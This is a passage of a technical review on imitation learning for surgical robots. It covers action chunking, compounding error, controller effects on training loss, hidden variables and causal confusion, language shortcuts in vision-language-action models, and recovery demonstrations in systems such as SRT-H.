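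That guarantee has conditions as well. The expert has to be able to steady the system, both the system and the expert's responses have to change smoothly, and the noise can't be too large. Contact often breaks the smoothness condition, since the force on a needle jumps the moment it touches something. The labels also have to record the commands the expert intended. When the researchers stored the noisy commands instead, the policy failed badly.

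In simulations of walking and running, a single round of noisy recording did about as well as DAgger, although the expert never saw the learner's attempts. But these experts were trained programs. A person whose instrument is shaking may grip harder, slow down or ignore the smallest movements, and the log would then differ from the behavior the researchers wanted to copy. Zhang and colleagues say that random noise may be a bad idea in very dexterous work. It would be hard to justify in a living patient. Recovery demonstrations, like those of the Johns Hopkins team, are a more controlled way to record an expert away from the usual path.

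### Whether chunks work for the reason given

Almost every current policy executes actions in chunks, and researchers commonly say the purpose is to limit compounding error. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues tested that explanation in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) and found a better one.

One experiment used diffusion policies that saw the two most recent camera frames and predicted 15 actions. It varied the chunk length, meaning how many of those actions the robot carried out before looking again. When the policies were trained on human demonstrations of four simulated tasks, such as screwing a leg onto a table or fitting a gear, success was, as usual, low when the robot looked after every action, highest at intermediate chunk lengths, and lower again for long chunks.

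Next they replaced the human expert with a program that chose its actions using only what was visible in the two latest frames. On all four tasks, success was now highest when the robot looked again after every action, or very nearly so. The peak in the middle came back on the table-leg task when they also gave the program some human habits, such as pauses of hidden length, private plans and a variable number of attempts at lining up the leg.

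A policy given only two frames has no record of how long a pause has lasted, so it may keep pausing. The arms in Cowling's ball-picking test, which never left their resting position, may have had the same problem. A long chunk of actions gets the robot through the pause and commits it to one plan. On this account, chunks mostly make up for the policy's lack of memory.

Zeng and colleagues then tested compounding error directly. They reasoned that if chunks work by limiting this error, limiting it in other ways should make chunks less necessary. They first trained policies on 100, 200, 400 and 1,000 demonstrations. With 100, even the policy that copied the memoryless program did best when it executed four actions at a time, as the compounding-error explanation predicts. From 200 upward, more data changed the best chunk length only slightly.

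The researchers also tried HG-DAgger, a version of DAgger in which a person decides when to step in. They started with policies trained on 200 demonstrations, ran each one, and collected its failed attempts. For each failure, a person marked when an expert should have taken over, and the simulator returned to that moment so the scripted expert could finish the task. Each of three rounds added 40 corrections, and the researchers repeated the process for each of five chunk lengths.

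The corrections made the best chunk length slightly shorter with the memoryless expert but did not noticeably change it with the expert that had human habits. They fixed many ordinary failures, such as missed insertions, but the robot kept lining up the leg over and over without ever inserting it. The corrections came from the same expert with the same hidden habits, so they may have reinforced this loop.

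Giving the policy more memory worked better. With 200 human demonstrations of the table-leg task, a policy that saw 16 or 20 frames did best when it executed only one or two actions at a time. With 1,000 demonstrations from the program with human habits, the best long-memory policy succeeded 93.2% of the time and the best two-frame policy 90.6%. The gain was small, but it came from policies that executed fewer than four actions at a time. With more memory, the best chunk length also got shorter on two real tasks with two robot arms, tipping a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a slip of paper into a tight bag.

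These results don't contradict the mathematics of Zhang and colleagues. Their experiment had used an expert without hidden habits to rule out this explanation, and chunks still helped. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the earlier result came from too little training data, or from an expert that succeeded only about 70% of the time. If researchers keep only the successful runs, the expert in the remaining data can appear to have memory even when it had none. Nobody has yet rerun the tool-hanging test with more data and a better expert, which would probably settle the question. The tests with more data and with corrections also covered only one simulated task. For now, compounding error seems to be a serious problem when demonstrations are scarce, as they usually are in surgical robotics, and a smaller one when there are more.

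### Cutting a chunk short

A fixed chunk length has to suit both free movement and delicate contact. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation*, let the length vary. Their system uses π0.5 to generate every chunk twice, from two almost identical samples of noise, and compares the results step by step. The robot carries out the movement as long as the two predictions stay close together. At the first step where they are too far apart, or the distance between them suddenly jumps, the robot stops, takes new images and plans again.

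The team built a two-armed robot with da Vinci-style instruments and recorded 600 demonstrations on artificial tissue. They then tested the system on a needle task and a cutting task, with 20 attempts at each. An attempt that failed at one stage also counted as a failure at every later stage.

| Stage | π0.5 with fixed chunks | π0.5 with chunks cut short |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the needle | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
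| Pick it up | 17 | 18 |
| Pass it to the other arm | 11 | 12 |
| Reach the marked tissue | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Lift it | 16 | 20 |
| Cut it free | 11 | 16 |

Performance on the needle task barely changed. Cutting improved a lot, though 20 attempts are too few to rule out luck. About half of that improvement came from reaching the right spot more often.

In a second comparison, with ten runs per setting, the robot cut the tissue free in 4 runs with the longest fixed chunks, 6 with the best fixed length (15 steps for this task), and 7 when chunks were cut short adaptively. Most of the gain therefore came from the robot observing more often, which a team could achieve by trying a few fixed lengths. The adaptive method saves the team from finding the right length for each task. In one trial that the researchers examined closely, the robot executed about 24 steps at a time while lifting and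 about 17 while cutting.

This fits the stability condition for chunks fairly well. Tissue under tension keeps changing shape as the scissors cut, so a plan made half a second earlier may no longer match it. But the method can detect an error only when two nearly identical samples of noise lead to different movements. They may both lead to the same wrong movement, which the robot would then carry out in full.

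### Why a low training loss can mislead

The low-level controller also determines how much harm each prediction error does. A common type, the PD controller, works like a spring and a shock absorber between the arm and its target. Its stiffness Kₚ sets how hard it pulls the arm toward the target position, and its damping K_d sets how strongly it resists motion.

*Tune to Learn* (Bronars, Park and Agrawal, 2026) found that policies with a higher training loss often do better in closed loop, depending on these two settings. Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, explains why with a model of how prediction errors pass through the controller. If the policy's target is off by a random amount with variance σ², then for a single joint the variance of the arm's position error settles at

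σ² × Kₚ / (2K_d)

Doubling the stiffness doubles the variance, and doubling the damping halves it. The training loss measures only the σ² part of this variance. Seo's bound on the probability of failure depends on the loss multiplied by the controller's amplification, so a policy with a lower loss can have a worse bound if its controller amplifies errors more.

Seo tested this on a simulated arm picking up a can and moving it. All the policies learned from the same expert movements, with the target positions recalculated for each controller. A run counted as a failure if the joints strayed too far from the expert's path at any point, even if the can arrived.

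| Controller | Loss on held-out demonstrations | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, heavily damped | 0.679 | 0% |
| Stiff, heavily damped | 0.382 | 1.3% |
| Soft, lightly damped | 0.714 | 21.3% |
| Stiff, lightly damped | 0.270 | 89.3% |

The policy with the lowest loss failed nine times in ten. Part of the reason is that a soft controller needs targets further ahead of the arm than a stiff one does to produce the same movement. Those targets are harder to predict, but an error of a given size moves the arm less.

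Offline error remains useful despite Seo's results, since Huang and colleagues found that it helps predict success. Comparing losses makes much more sense when the controller stays the same than when it changes. Seo's model assumes that prediction errors are small and independent from one step to the next. In that model, the position error levels off however long the task lasts, because the policy never reacts to its own drift. That reaction causes the growth that Simchowitz and colleagues describe, so a real robot can suffer from both problems.

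### For and against the three views

This evidence supports the coverage view, which said that errors needn't grow where demonstrations cover the surrounding situations. Zhang and colleagues came close to the ideal test by disturbing the expert during some recordings, and they matched DAgger without using the learner's attempts. But the kind of coverage matters. Thousands of hours of smooth expert work on many organs could still be like the log with x = 0 in every row. The learner needs examples of how the expert responds to being slightly off course, and a skilled operator produces few of those by accident.

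Some failures that look like missing data also have other causes. Pfeifer, Pronovost and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning*, improved on standard behavior cloning by 15–46% across a range of tasks without collecting new demonstrations. Their policy keeps the demonstrations after training. In a new situation, it looks up the most similar recorded ones, predicts an action from each based on how the new situation differs from it, and combines the predictions. This makes the policy less likely to respond very differently to nearly identical scenes. The method can't supply a response that no demonstration contains, but the improvement shows that ordinary training leaves some of the information in the demonstrations unused. A longer memory and a softer controller also changed the results without new demonstrations.

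The feedback view's prediction that errors would grow until training included situations the policy reaches itself now looks too strong, since noisy demonstrations can also prevent this growth in simulation. Corrections also failed to stop the endless lining-up in the table-leg task. Feedback still has an advantage where noise isn't practical. Small random movements show how an expert handles small deviations, but they will rarely produce failures such as a dropped needle or a clip stuck halfway onto the duct, which may well occur in a policy's own attempts.

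The theorem of Simchowitz and colleagues applies even to a learner that knows how good or bad every outcome would be, which is its most important detail for the purpose view. A robot could know exactly what the clip is for and still drift away from the duct if it doesn't know how the instrument and the tissue respond to its commands. If it did know how they respond, it could rule out the policies that make errors grow. That gives some support to planning toward a goal, but only for a robot with a good model of soft tissue, and none of these experiments tested a robot that plans toward a goal it has inferred.

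## What the expert knew that the recording left out

The worst-case results about growing errors assume an expert who always responds to the same situation in the same way. Real recordings often break this assumption because the expert may be responding to something the robot can't observe. A surgeon may feel tissue begin to give, see depth in a stereo display, or remember what happened a minute ago. If the policy receives none of this information, identical images can come with different actions that were each correct.

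### Averaging over a hidden variable

Suppose a surgeon demonstrates how to pull tissue aside. In 70% of the recordings the tissue is firm, and the surgeon pulls it 10 mm. In the other 30% it is fragile, and the surgeon feels this and stops at 3 mm. The images look alike. Write z for the hidden variable, which here is the strength of the tissue. A policy trained to minimize squared error does best by averaging the surgeon's actions over z:

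best action = Σ p(z | o) × a(z) = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 3 = 7.9 mm

The surgeon never pulled anything 7.9 mm. That is too little for firm tissue and almost 5 mm too much for fragile tissue. Other training objectives lead to different mistakes:

| What training rewards | What the policy does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Small squared error | Always pulls 7.9 mm | Every pull is wrong |
| Small absolute error (the main term for ACT) | Always pulls 10 mm, the median | Fragile tissue gets 10 mm in 30% of all trials |
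| Matching the spread of actions (as in diffusion) | Pulls 10 mm in 70% of trials and 3 mm in the rest | Fragile tissue gets 10 mm in 21% of all trials, and firm tissue gets 3 mm in another 21% |

A diffusion policy can represent both actions, which helps when a robot can pass an obstacle on either side. It doesn't help much here, because only one of the two pulls suits the tissue in front of the robot.

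A million more recordings would only make the 70% estimate more precise. The lowest possible squared error would stay at about 10.3 mm², or a typical miss of 3.2 mm, until the log included something that reveals z.

The surgeon in this example always knew how strong the tissue was, so no recording shows what to do without knowing. A careful person with numb hands would pull 3 mm, look at the tissue and then decide whether to continue. A policy could do the same if fragile tissue looks different under tension and the policy takes a new image at 3 mm instead of carrying out all 10 mm as one chunk. But if fragile and strong tissue still look the same at 3 mm, the policy can't learn from the recordings to stop there, because they don't show that a tear is worse than a short pull.

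### A policy's own actions as false evidence

Memory can also mislead a policy. In the recordings, the surgeon pulled tissue beyond 3 mm only when it was firm. Suppose the policy happens to choose the long pull on fragile tissue and reaches 5 mm. Its memory now contains a 5 mm pull, which in every recording meant firm tissue, so it keeps pulling. A long pull was good evidence of firm tissue in the recordings because the surgeon had felt the tissue, but here the policy chose it by guessing.

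In the simplest example in *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), one box holds a prize and another a frog, and an expert who knows which is which always opens the one with the prize. A model trained on the expert's choices learns that opening a box produces a prize. When the model has to choose without knowing where the prize is, it picks a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, although the real chance is one half. The paper calls this kind of mistake a self-delusion.

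The mistake comes from one extra term in Bayes' rule:

Own action taken as evidence: p(z | a, o) ∝ p(z) × p(a | z) × p(o | z, a)

Own action taken as a choice: p(z | do(a), o) ∝ p(z) × p(o | z, a)

Here o is what the policy observes after acting, and do(a) means that the policy chose the action itself. The extra term, p(a | z), is how likely the expert would have been to take action a given z. It belongs in the formula only when the expert chose the action.

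A second example has five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the policy tries machine 3 and wins nothing. A loss is three times as likely if machine 3 is an ordinary one, so the odds that machine 3 rather than machine 1 is the best should fall to a third of what they were. But an expert would be six times as likely to play machine 3 if it were the best. A policy that counts its own choice as evidence also multiplies the odds by six, so they double, and the policy becomes more confident in machine 3 after losing on it. In three sample runs of 20 rounds, policies that made this mistake settled on the wrong machine twice. With the correct formula, the policy found the best machine in all three.

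Ortega and colleagues argue that no amount of recorded data fixes this in general. The policy needs the expert's answers in situations that its own guesses have produced, which DAgger collects but a recording doesn't contain. They add that the effect is negligible when the observations reveal z clearly.

The mistake also does no harm when z is only the expert's private plan. If half the experts pass an obstacle on the left, a policy that has started left can safely continue as if the plan were to go left. That may be why a longer memory helped in Zeng and colleagues' table-leg experiments, where the hidden variables were mostly pauses and private plans.

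### Causal confusion

Sometimes the recording does contain the reason for an action, along with something else that predicts the action equally well. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a car. A network learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can get a low training error by braking when the light is on. On the road this policy fails, because the light doesn't come on until the car brakes. A network of the same design that never sees the dashboard drives well.

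They then added this kind of cue to several standard tasks by showing the policy its previous action. In Pong, this lowered the policy's error on held-out demonstrations but also lowered its score in play. They cite a similar result from a driving simulator, where a policy that saw the car's recent path predicted the expert's actions better than one that didn't, but drove about half as far and collided almost twice as often.

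*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes the copycat problem, in which a policy learns to repeat the expert's previous action. In a log with 30 rows per second, each command is nearly the same as the one before, so copying the previous command gives a low error on almost every row. It fails on the few rows where the expert starts, stops or changes direction.

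de Haan and colleagues proposed training one network that can act on any subset of its inputs and then finding the right subset. Either an expert answers questions about situations where the subsets disagree, or the robot tries them out. This took far fewer questions than DAgger, but it still required more than the recordings. Later remedies have mostly dealt with one kind of cue at a time. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) finds that none of them has been shown to work on another kind, and calls the whole family "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem."

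### When the scene gives the task away

Telling the robot what to do in words looks like an easy way to supply the expert's intention. But training may give a vision-language-action model little reason to use the words. *APT* (2026) shows why with a short calculation. For the best possible policies of each kind,

loss without the instruction − loss with the instruction ≤ H(ℓ | v)

where H(ℓ | v) measures how uncertain the instruction ℓ remains once the policy has seen the image v. If every training scene came with only one instruction, H is zero, and a policy that ignores the words can match the expert just as well. If ten instructions were equally likely in the same scene, H is about 3.3 bits, and ignoring them could be costly.

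Experiments support this. *LangForce* (2026) trained a model without any instructions, and it succeeded in 44.6% of attempts across 24 simulated tasks, against 47.8% for the normal version. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested models on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. When they left the instruction blank, the model OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, its success fell almost to zero. In 50 such attempts reported in *Ground, Guide, Act* (2026), the robot never lifted the newly requested object and lifted the old one 94% of the time.

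Some models rely on the instructions more than others. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 97–100% of attempts at the object tasks when the instructions were unreadable, while π0.5's success rate fell to 62–72%. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) also reports a weaker shortcut in π0.5 and describes these failures as varying in degree with the model's design and training.

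π0.5 has a shortcut of its own, though. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, swapped the requested object with another one. π0.5 usually reached for the place where the requested object had stood in training, and it got to the object itself in only 42 of 200 attempts. Yet the network had located the object, since the part that processes the object's name responded strongly to its new position.

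The instruction influences the action along two routes inside the network, one through the parts of the image that match the object's name and the other directly from the words to the action. Under a stricter count, the normal model reached the moved object 29 times in 200. Blocking the image route reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. When the objects were in their usual places, the robot reached the right one 199 times in 200 even with the direct route blocked, so ordinary tests would not reveal the conflict. Zhang, Li and colleagues then strengthened the image route and suppressed the direct one while the robot was working, without retraining. On a larger set of moved objects, task success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%.

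The training data does not explain all of this. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, found that models trained on identical data differ a great deal. They taught a real robot to move a purple cup to the left with a blue towel in view, and a green cup to the right without the towel. Then they swapped the instructions. One variant of SmolVLA went by the cup and towel in every attempt and never carried out the instruction. The standard SmolVLA, trained on the same 200 demonstrations, went by the cup and towel in 27.5% of attempts and carried out the instruction in 47.5%.

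Their remedy keeps shifting the image features that reveal the task during training, which makes the words a more reliable guide. Success on the swapped instructions rose to 100% for the variant and 92.5% for the standard model. The method was less reliable for π0.5 in simulation, where the model from one of three training runs still followed the misleading cue about 90% of the time. The researchers also used swapped cases to decide how strongly to apply the method, so someone had to know what the misleading cue was.

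A robot trained on the gallbladder recordings may learn a similar shortcut, since the surgical clips already in place largely reveal which task comes next. The corrective instructions in SRT-H should make this shortcut less effective, because several of them can apply to the same scene.

### An appendectomy learned from hand-held instruments

Most surgeons who operate through small incisions hold the instruments themselves, so no robot records their movements. To capture these movements and train a robot on them, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) in Seoul attached a small logger to the shaft of each instrument, outside the body (*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*). The logger measured how the shaft turned and tilted, how far it went in and how wide the jaws were open. It did not measure force, although a surgeon can feel some resistance through such an instrument.

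The team collected 849 usable demonstrations, totaling 135 minutes, from appendectomies on four live rabbits. On each rabbit, the surgeon rehearsed the cut several times with the cutting instrument's current off and cut through the appendix only once with it on. At most four of the 849 demonstrations therefore show what the current does to tissue.

The diffusion policy trained on these recordings took as input the endoscope image and the turn, tilt and depth of both instruments. The team withheld the jaw opening because a policy given it learns "it is closed now, so keep closing." This is the copycat problem again, since closed jaws stay closed in most rows of the log. The current opening therefore predicts the next one very well but is a poor guide to when the jaws should move. The jaws are still visible in the image, so withholding the number makes this shortcut harder to learn but doesn't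 rule it out.

The policy's input covered only 0.2 seconds, too little to show how far the operation had progressed, so the team also gave the policy the surgical phase: approaching to grasp, lifting, approaching to cut, or cutting. People checked the phase labels for the training data, and a second network was supposed to estimate the phase from video during the operation.

The team compared 31 designs in simulation, training them on 533 earlier recordings from dead rabbits and testing each in 16 runs. When given the correct phase, the chosen policy lifted the appendix in 81% of runs. When a network trained on the demonstration videos estimated the phase instead, the success rate fell to 31%. Yee and colleagues conclude that a wrong phase does harm and that the correct phase adds little information. The evidence that the correct phase adds little is thin, because it comes from removing the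 phase from a much weaker policy, which completed the approach to the cut in 2 of 16 runs with the phase and 1 of 16 without it.

On the real robot, the phase estimator jumped ahead to the final phase, typically within about 10 seconds, so the surgeon selected the phase by pressing a key during the live operations. The estimator still ran and supplied two timing inputs, but the phase it estimated matched the surgeon's choice only 24.6% of the time, about the same as the 25% expected from random guessing among four phases.

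A log can also record information at the wrong time. The first version of the logger smoothed its depth readings, so they lagged about a third of a second behind the tilt readings. A policy trained without correcting the delays lifted the appendix in 19% of runs, compared with 81% for one trained with the correction. Its offline error was slightly lower (0.138 versus 0.148) because the test data contained the same delays.

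Offline error was just as misleading when the team decided how much of a pretrained image network to retrain. Here, a safety violation means that the instrument's shaft strayed more than 10 mm from its entry point in the body:

| Blocks of the image network retrained | Offline error | Runs with a safety violation | Runs that safely reached the cut site and closed the jaws on tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
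| 0 | 0.152 | 6% | 44% |
| 1 | 0.148 | 19% | 81% |
| 2 | 0.146 | 19% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.143 | 56% | 38% |
| 4 | 0.142 | 69% | 31% |

Choosing by offline error would have meant choosing the most dangerous policy in the table. The team retrained one block.

The final policy, trained only on the live-animal recordings, was then tried once on each of four more rabbits. It completed the appendectomy in three, after 15 to 34 seconds in control. The surgeon positioned the instruments beforehand, chose the phases and could take over at any time. In the fourth rabbit, the arm controller stopped the robot at the handover because of its joint limits, before the policy had acted, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of follow-up.

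The policy succeeded all three times it got to act, but a policy that works only half the time would do the same one time in eight. The team also reports that the cutting jaws were closed whenever the policy applied current. This is little evidence of what the policy had learned, because a separate safety rule blocked the current unless the jaws were closed.

### Depth and the blue drape

In open surgery, an assistant often keeps the loose thread out of the way while the surgeon sews. In *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained four policies to do this with a cheap robot arm, using 160 demonstrations on a silicone pad. In the main test, the robot had to find and grasp a thread that a person held still. ACT succeeded in 50% of 20 attempts, the diffusion policy and SmolVLA in 65%, and π0 in 75%.

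The robots failed most often by misjudging depth. As the number of demonstrations grew from 32 to 160, they stopped making aimless movements, but depth errors still caused 20–35% of attempts to fail. This would be expected if the images don't contain enough information to judge depth. The two cameras supplied different information. Without the side camera, depth errors rose to 40–65%, and without the camera on the arm, the robots missed to the left or right in 30–45% of attempts.

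A blue surgical drape surrounded the pad in every demonstration. When the researchers removed it and exposed the cluttered table underneath, all four policies got worse:

| Policy | Successes with the drape | Successes without it | Main failure without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 10 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Wrong depth (14) |
| Diffusion policy | 13 | 2 | No coherent attempt (18) |
| SmolVLA | 13 | 8 | Wrong depth (11) |
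| π0 | 15 | 10 | Wrong depth (8) |

Wang and colleagues suggest that ACT had been using the background to estimate depth. If so, the causal confusion arose because the policy had no good measure of depth. Training reinforces any cue that helps predict the action, and the edge of a drape may be the best substitute.

π0 did much better when it worked with a surgeon, following the thread successfully for 23 of 25 stitches. But the surgeon could nudge the thread a few millimeters toward the gripper, as one might for a human assistant. Some of what the policy lacked came from the person it was helping.

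Extra cameras can't always be added inside the body, and they aren't always needed, because a stereo endoscope already records two slightly different views from which a network can work out depth. In *Learning Surgical Robotic Manipulation with 3D Spatial Priors*, Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to reconstruct surgical scenes in 3D, mainly from 30,000 pairs of synthetic images, then used its internal features as input to a policy. The robot completed a knot-tying task in 7 of 10 attempts. ACT and a diffusion policy using only endoscope images succeeded in 0 and 1, and an SRT policy with extra cameras on the instruments succeeded in 2. On a removed gallbladder, the new policy grasped the organ and made the cutting motion in the right place in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with none for ACT or the diffusion policy.

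These policies differ in more than depth, but the team also ran a more controlled comparison. When it skipped the training on surgical scenes and kept the rest of the design, the robot's success at picking up a peg from its usual area fell from 10 out of 10 to 2 out of 10, and it tied no knots. The images contained the depth information, but 200 knot-tying demonstrations were not enough for the policy to learn to extract it.

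ACT also learned a shortcut in the peg task. The peg was in one area in two-thirds of the demonstrations, and ACT tended to reach there even when the peg was somewhere else.

### Teaching a policy to recognize the phase

The phase estimator failed in the rabbit study, but the phase can still help a policy that is able to recognize it. In *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction*, Mazza, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to assist with bowel surgery. The surgeon points at a piece of bowel, and the robot grasps it, waits for the surgeon to grasp the other end, then pulls it straight and keeps it taut. They gave ACT a separate output network for each of five phases. A classifier estimates the phase from the current endoscope images and blends the outputs accordingly.

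After training on 120 demonstrations on artificial bowel, this version completed the whole task in 17 of 20 attempts, compared with 10 for ordinary ACT. It also succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts on bowel removed from pigs, without further training. After training with more varied camera angles, it succeeded in 18 of 22 attempts from angles that were not in its training data.

The phase was probably easier to recognize here than in the rabbits, because most changes of phase follow something the surgeon visibly does. The classifier was also trained together with the policy, and because of the blending, a doubtful estimate needn't switch the robot abruptly to the wrong behavior. But recognizing the phase did not solve the depth problem. In early trials on live pigs, Mazza and colleagues found that the lack of depth information clearly contributed to failed grasps.

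π0.5 and SmolVLA never completed this task, and π0.5 sometimes started pulling before it had hold of the bowel. Mazza and colleagues attribute this to having too little data for such large models. But π0 was the best policy in the suture tests with only 160 demonstrations, so the size of the dataset can't be the whole explanation. The bowel team also replaced the robot's position readings, which these models normally use, with zeros.

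### What better sensors and memory can repair

When the hidden variable is a physical quantity, a sensor can measure it. Force is the obvious one to add next, since none of these surgical policies received a force reading. But the sensor must be in place during the demonstrations. If engineers add it afterward, the policy will receive readings that were never paired with an expert's action in its training data.

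Memory can help a policy track its progress and how tissue has responded so far, but it can't reveal something that has had no visible effect yet. In the pulling example, if fragile tissue looks normal until it tears, remembering the last minute of video won't help the policy avoid tearing it.

Neither remedy fixes causal confusion, and both can make it worse, because the policy could use any new input as a shortcut. The jaw sensor in the rabbit study was accurate, but the policy did better without it. A sharper camera would show the cystic duct more clearly, but a policy could still rely on the duct's usual position on the left.

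Preventing this requires different data or a different training method. The coverage view works well when someone can identify the misleading cue and vary it, as with the towel, but it doesn't easily explain why two models trained on the same demonstrations rely on the cue to such different degrees. Feedback works better when a policy uses its own guesses as if they were evidence, because it supplies the expert's answer in that situation, which the recordings lack.

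The results on instructions are a reason for caution about the purpose view, because stating the goal in words helped little when the scene already predicted the task. But a robot that can't tell firm tissue from fragile needs some idea of what the pull is for and how much harm a tear would do, and the surgeon's 10 mm and 3 mm pulls show neither.

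## Whether recovery from mistakes has to be demonstrated

The surgeon in the pulling example never tore the tissue, so those recordings give a policy no example of what to do after a tear. Most collections of demonstrations have the same gap, because skilled operators make few mistakes and researchers often discard the recordings that contain them. If an operator misses 2% of grasps, a thousand recordings with one grasp each contain about 20 misses. If a reviewer discards half of those as flawed, about ten remain to cover every way a grasp can go wrong.

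Those ten may also be the wrong ones. An operator with a 3D view rarely closes the jaws short of the target, but this could be the most common mistake for a policy that judges depth badly. When Hansen and colleagues overlaid the instrument paths from their gallbladder recordings, the paths from ordinary demonstrations were similar and converged on the target. The paths from recovery demonstrations, which the team had to stage, varied much more.

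How much the gap matters depends on the kind of failure. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LEAF*, distinguish slips from traps. A slip, such as a missed grasp, is a failure that repeating the action can fix. A trap persists until the robot changes its strategy. Their example is a lock that opens counterclockwise, where a robot that keeps turning the key clockwise will never open it. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of succeeding within k tries is

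1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each try has a probability p = 0.7 of success, three tries are enough 97% of the time. In a trap, p is zero for the strategy the robot started with, so that strategy fails however many times the robot repeats it. Many real failures fall between these two cases, because a failed try can change the scene. Jaws that miss a needle may push it under a fold of tissue, which makes the next try harder. Cutting the wrong tube is neither a slip nor a trap, since the robot can only stop and hand over to a surgeon.

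### The dropped needle

The Surgical Robot Transformer, a 2024 system from Axel Krieger's group, tied 18 knots in 20 attempts. In Popular Science's *Watch a robot operate on a pork loin*, Krieger describes a behavior it wasn't taught: "if it drops the needle, it will automatically pick it up and continue."

Krieger was right that nobody had taught the robot to recover, but the training data suggest a fairly ordinary explanation for why it could. Kim and colleagues recorded 250 demonstrations in which the operator picked up a needle from a random place inside a marked area and passed it to the other gripper. The policy acts only on the current images. If it drops the needle in that area, the next images look much like the start of another demonstration, so it picks the needle up as the operator did, without having to detect that anything went wrong.

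If this explanation is correct, the robot should recover when a mistake leaves the scene in a familiar state and struggle when it doesn't. The handover results loosely fit this prediction. In an early version that defined each movement relative to the moving tool, the robot grasped the needle in all nine trials but completed only five handovers. Kim and colleagues noticed that the grippers turned correctly but moved to the wrong place. No demonstration starts with one gripper holding the needle and the other closed on nothing, so the policy had no familiar action to use. The final version completed all nine handovers, so it had few mistakes to recover from.

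Krieger's remark doesn't include a success rate. If something about the needle caused the robot to drop it every time, a policy without memory would make the robot keep picking it up and dropping it until somebody stopped the trial.

*FlowScope* (2026), a later needle project, didn't assume that a policy would learn to recover without being shown how. It ran an ACT policy on a surgical robot and recorded a correction when the policy began to miss the needle, collecting 341 corrections in all. A trial counted as a success if the robot picked up the needle within three tries, so it could miss twice and still pass. A policy that succeeds on 60% of independent tries would pass 94% of such trials.

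### Five thousand staged mistakes

Krieger's group designed SRT-H, the gallbladder system, to recover from mistakes. Every three seconds, the upper policy processes the five most recent endoscope frames. It produces a task instruction, such as "place second clip on left tube," and a corrective instruction, such as "move the right gripper away from me." It also sets a correction flag. The lower policy, which moves the arms, receives the corrective instruction if the flag is true and the task instruction otherwise.

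The system learned what counts as a mistake from the way the team sorted its recordings. The team kept the recovery demonstrations, which began with staged mistakes such as misaligned grippers, in separate folders from the ordinary ones. During training, the flag was true for everything in the recovery folders and false for everything else. Nobody wrote down a definition of a mistake, so the upper policy counts anything that looks like the recovery recordings as one.

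Accounts differ on how much data this took. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports roughly 16,000 short sequences totaling 17 hours. The published dataset is larger, with about 13,188 ordinary demonstrations and 5,155 recoveries. The recoveries average 4.7 seconds and total about 6.8 hours, nearly a third of the recorded time. They cover grasping, the six clip placements and the two cuts, with an average of around 570 per task, but not the eight tasks in which the arm returns to its starting position.

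Hansen and colleagues began every recovery with an instrument in an unusual place. This is efficient because many different errors leave a tool slightly off target, and the same small movement corrects them all. But it limits what the robot can learn, since the recoveries don't include removing a locked clip from the wrong spot or searching for one that fell.

The recoveries in the team's videos are of the same kind. In one, the clip applier heads for both tubes at once, and the upper policy corrects it so that it clips only one. In others, the applier overshoots the tube or the forceps miss the gallbladder. The robot caught all of these mistakes while it could still fix them by moving the gripper, which would not have been enough if the clip had locked across both tubes.

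### Eight successes in eight attempts

SRT-H achieved a perfect result on eight new gallbladders, although according to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* it made mistakes along the way and had to correct itself.

If a robot completed each of the 17 tasks 97% of the time and could not retry the ones it failed, it would finish only about 60% of procedures (0.97¹⁷ ≈ 0.60). It would finish eight procedures in a row less than 2% of the time.

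The upper policy makes mistakes despite the perfect result. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that it chose the right task instruction 97% of the time, the right flag 95% of the time, and the right corrective instruction, out of 18 kinds of motion, 70% of the time. It makes about 100 decisions in five minutes, so 95% accuracy would mean about five wrong flags. The design tolerates these errors because the upper policy chooses again three seconds later. If its errors were independent, it would choose the wrong correction twice in a row only 9% of the time. Moving the wrong way for three seconds is harmless in open space but may not be when the jaws are around an artery.

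Eight successes in eight procedures are also compatible with a robot that fails on more than a third of gallbladders, because the exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 63% to 100%. To finish 63% of procedures, a robot needs to complete each task about 97.3% of the time, counting the tasks it completes after recovering from a mistake. Showing that a robot finishes more than 90% of procedures would take about 36 successes without a failure.

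Kim and colleagues tested four reduced versions of the design to find out which parts mattered. One had no corrective instructions, one had no cameras on the instruments, one skipped the extra DAgger training of the upper policy, and one replaced the two policies with a single network. They compared success, speed and recovery, and they credit the two-level design with improving recovery. But none of the four versions kept that design and removed only the recovery demonstrations, so the tests don't show whether the 5,155 staged mistakes were needed.

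The team also compared the robot with an expert surgeon, using instruments modified to make clipping and cutting motions without affecting the tissue so that both could work on the same organs. The robot took a shorter and smoother path but was nearly 41% slower. Neither had to deal with a bad clip or a partial cut, so the comparison covers ordinary movement but not how well each handles such problems.

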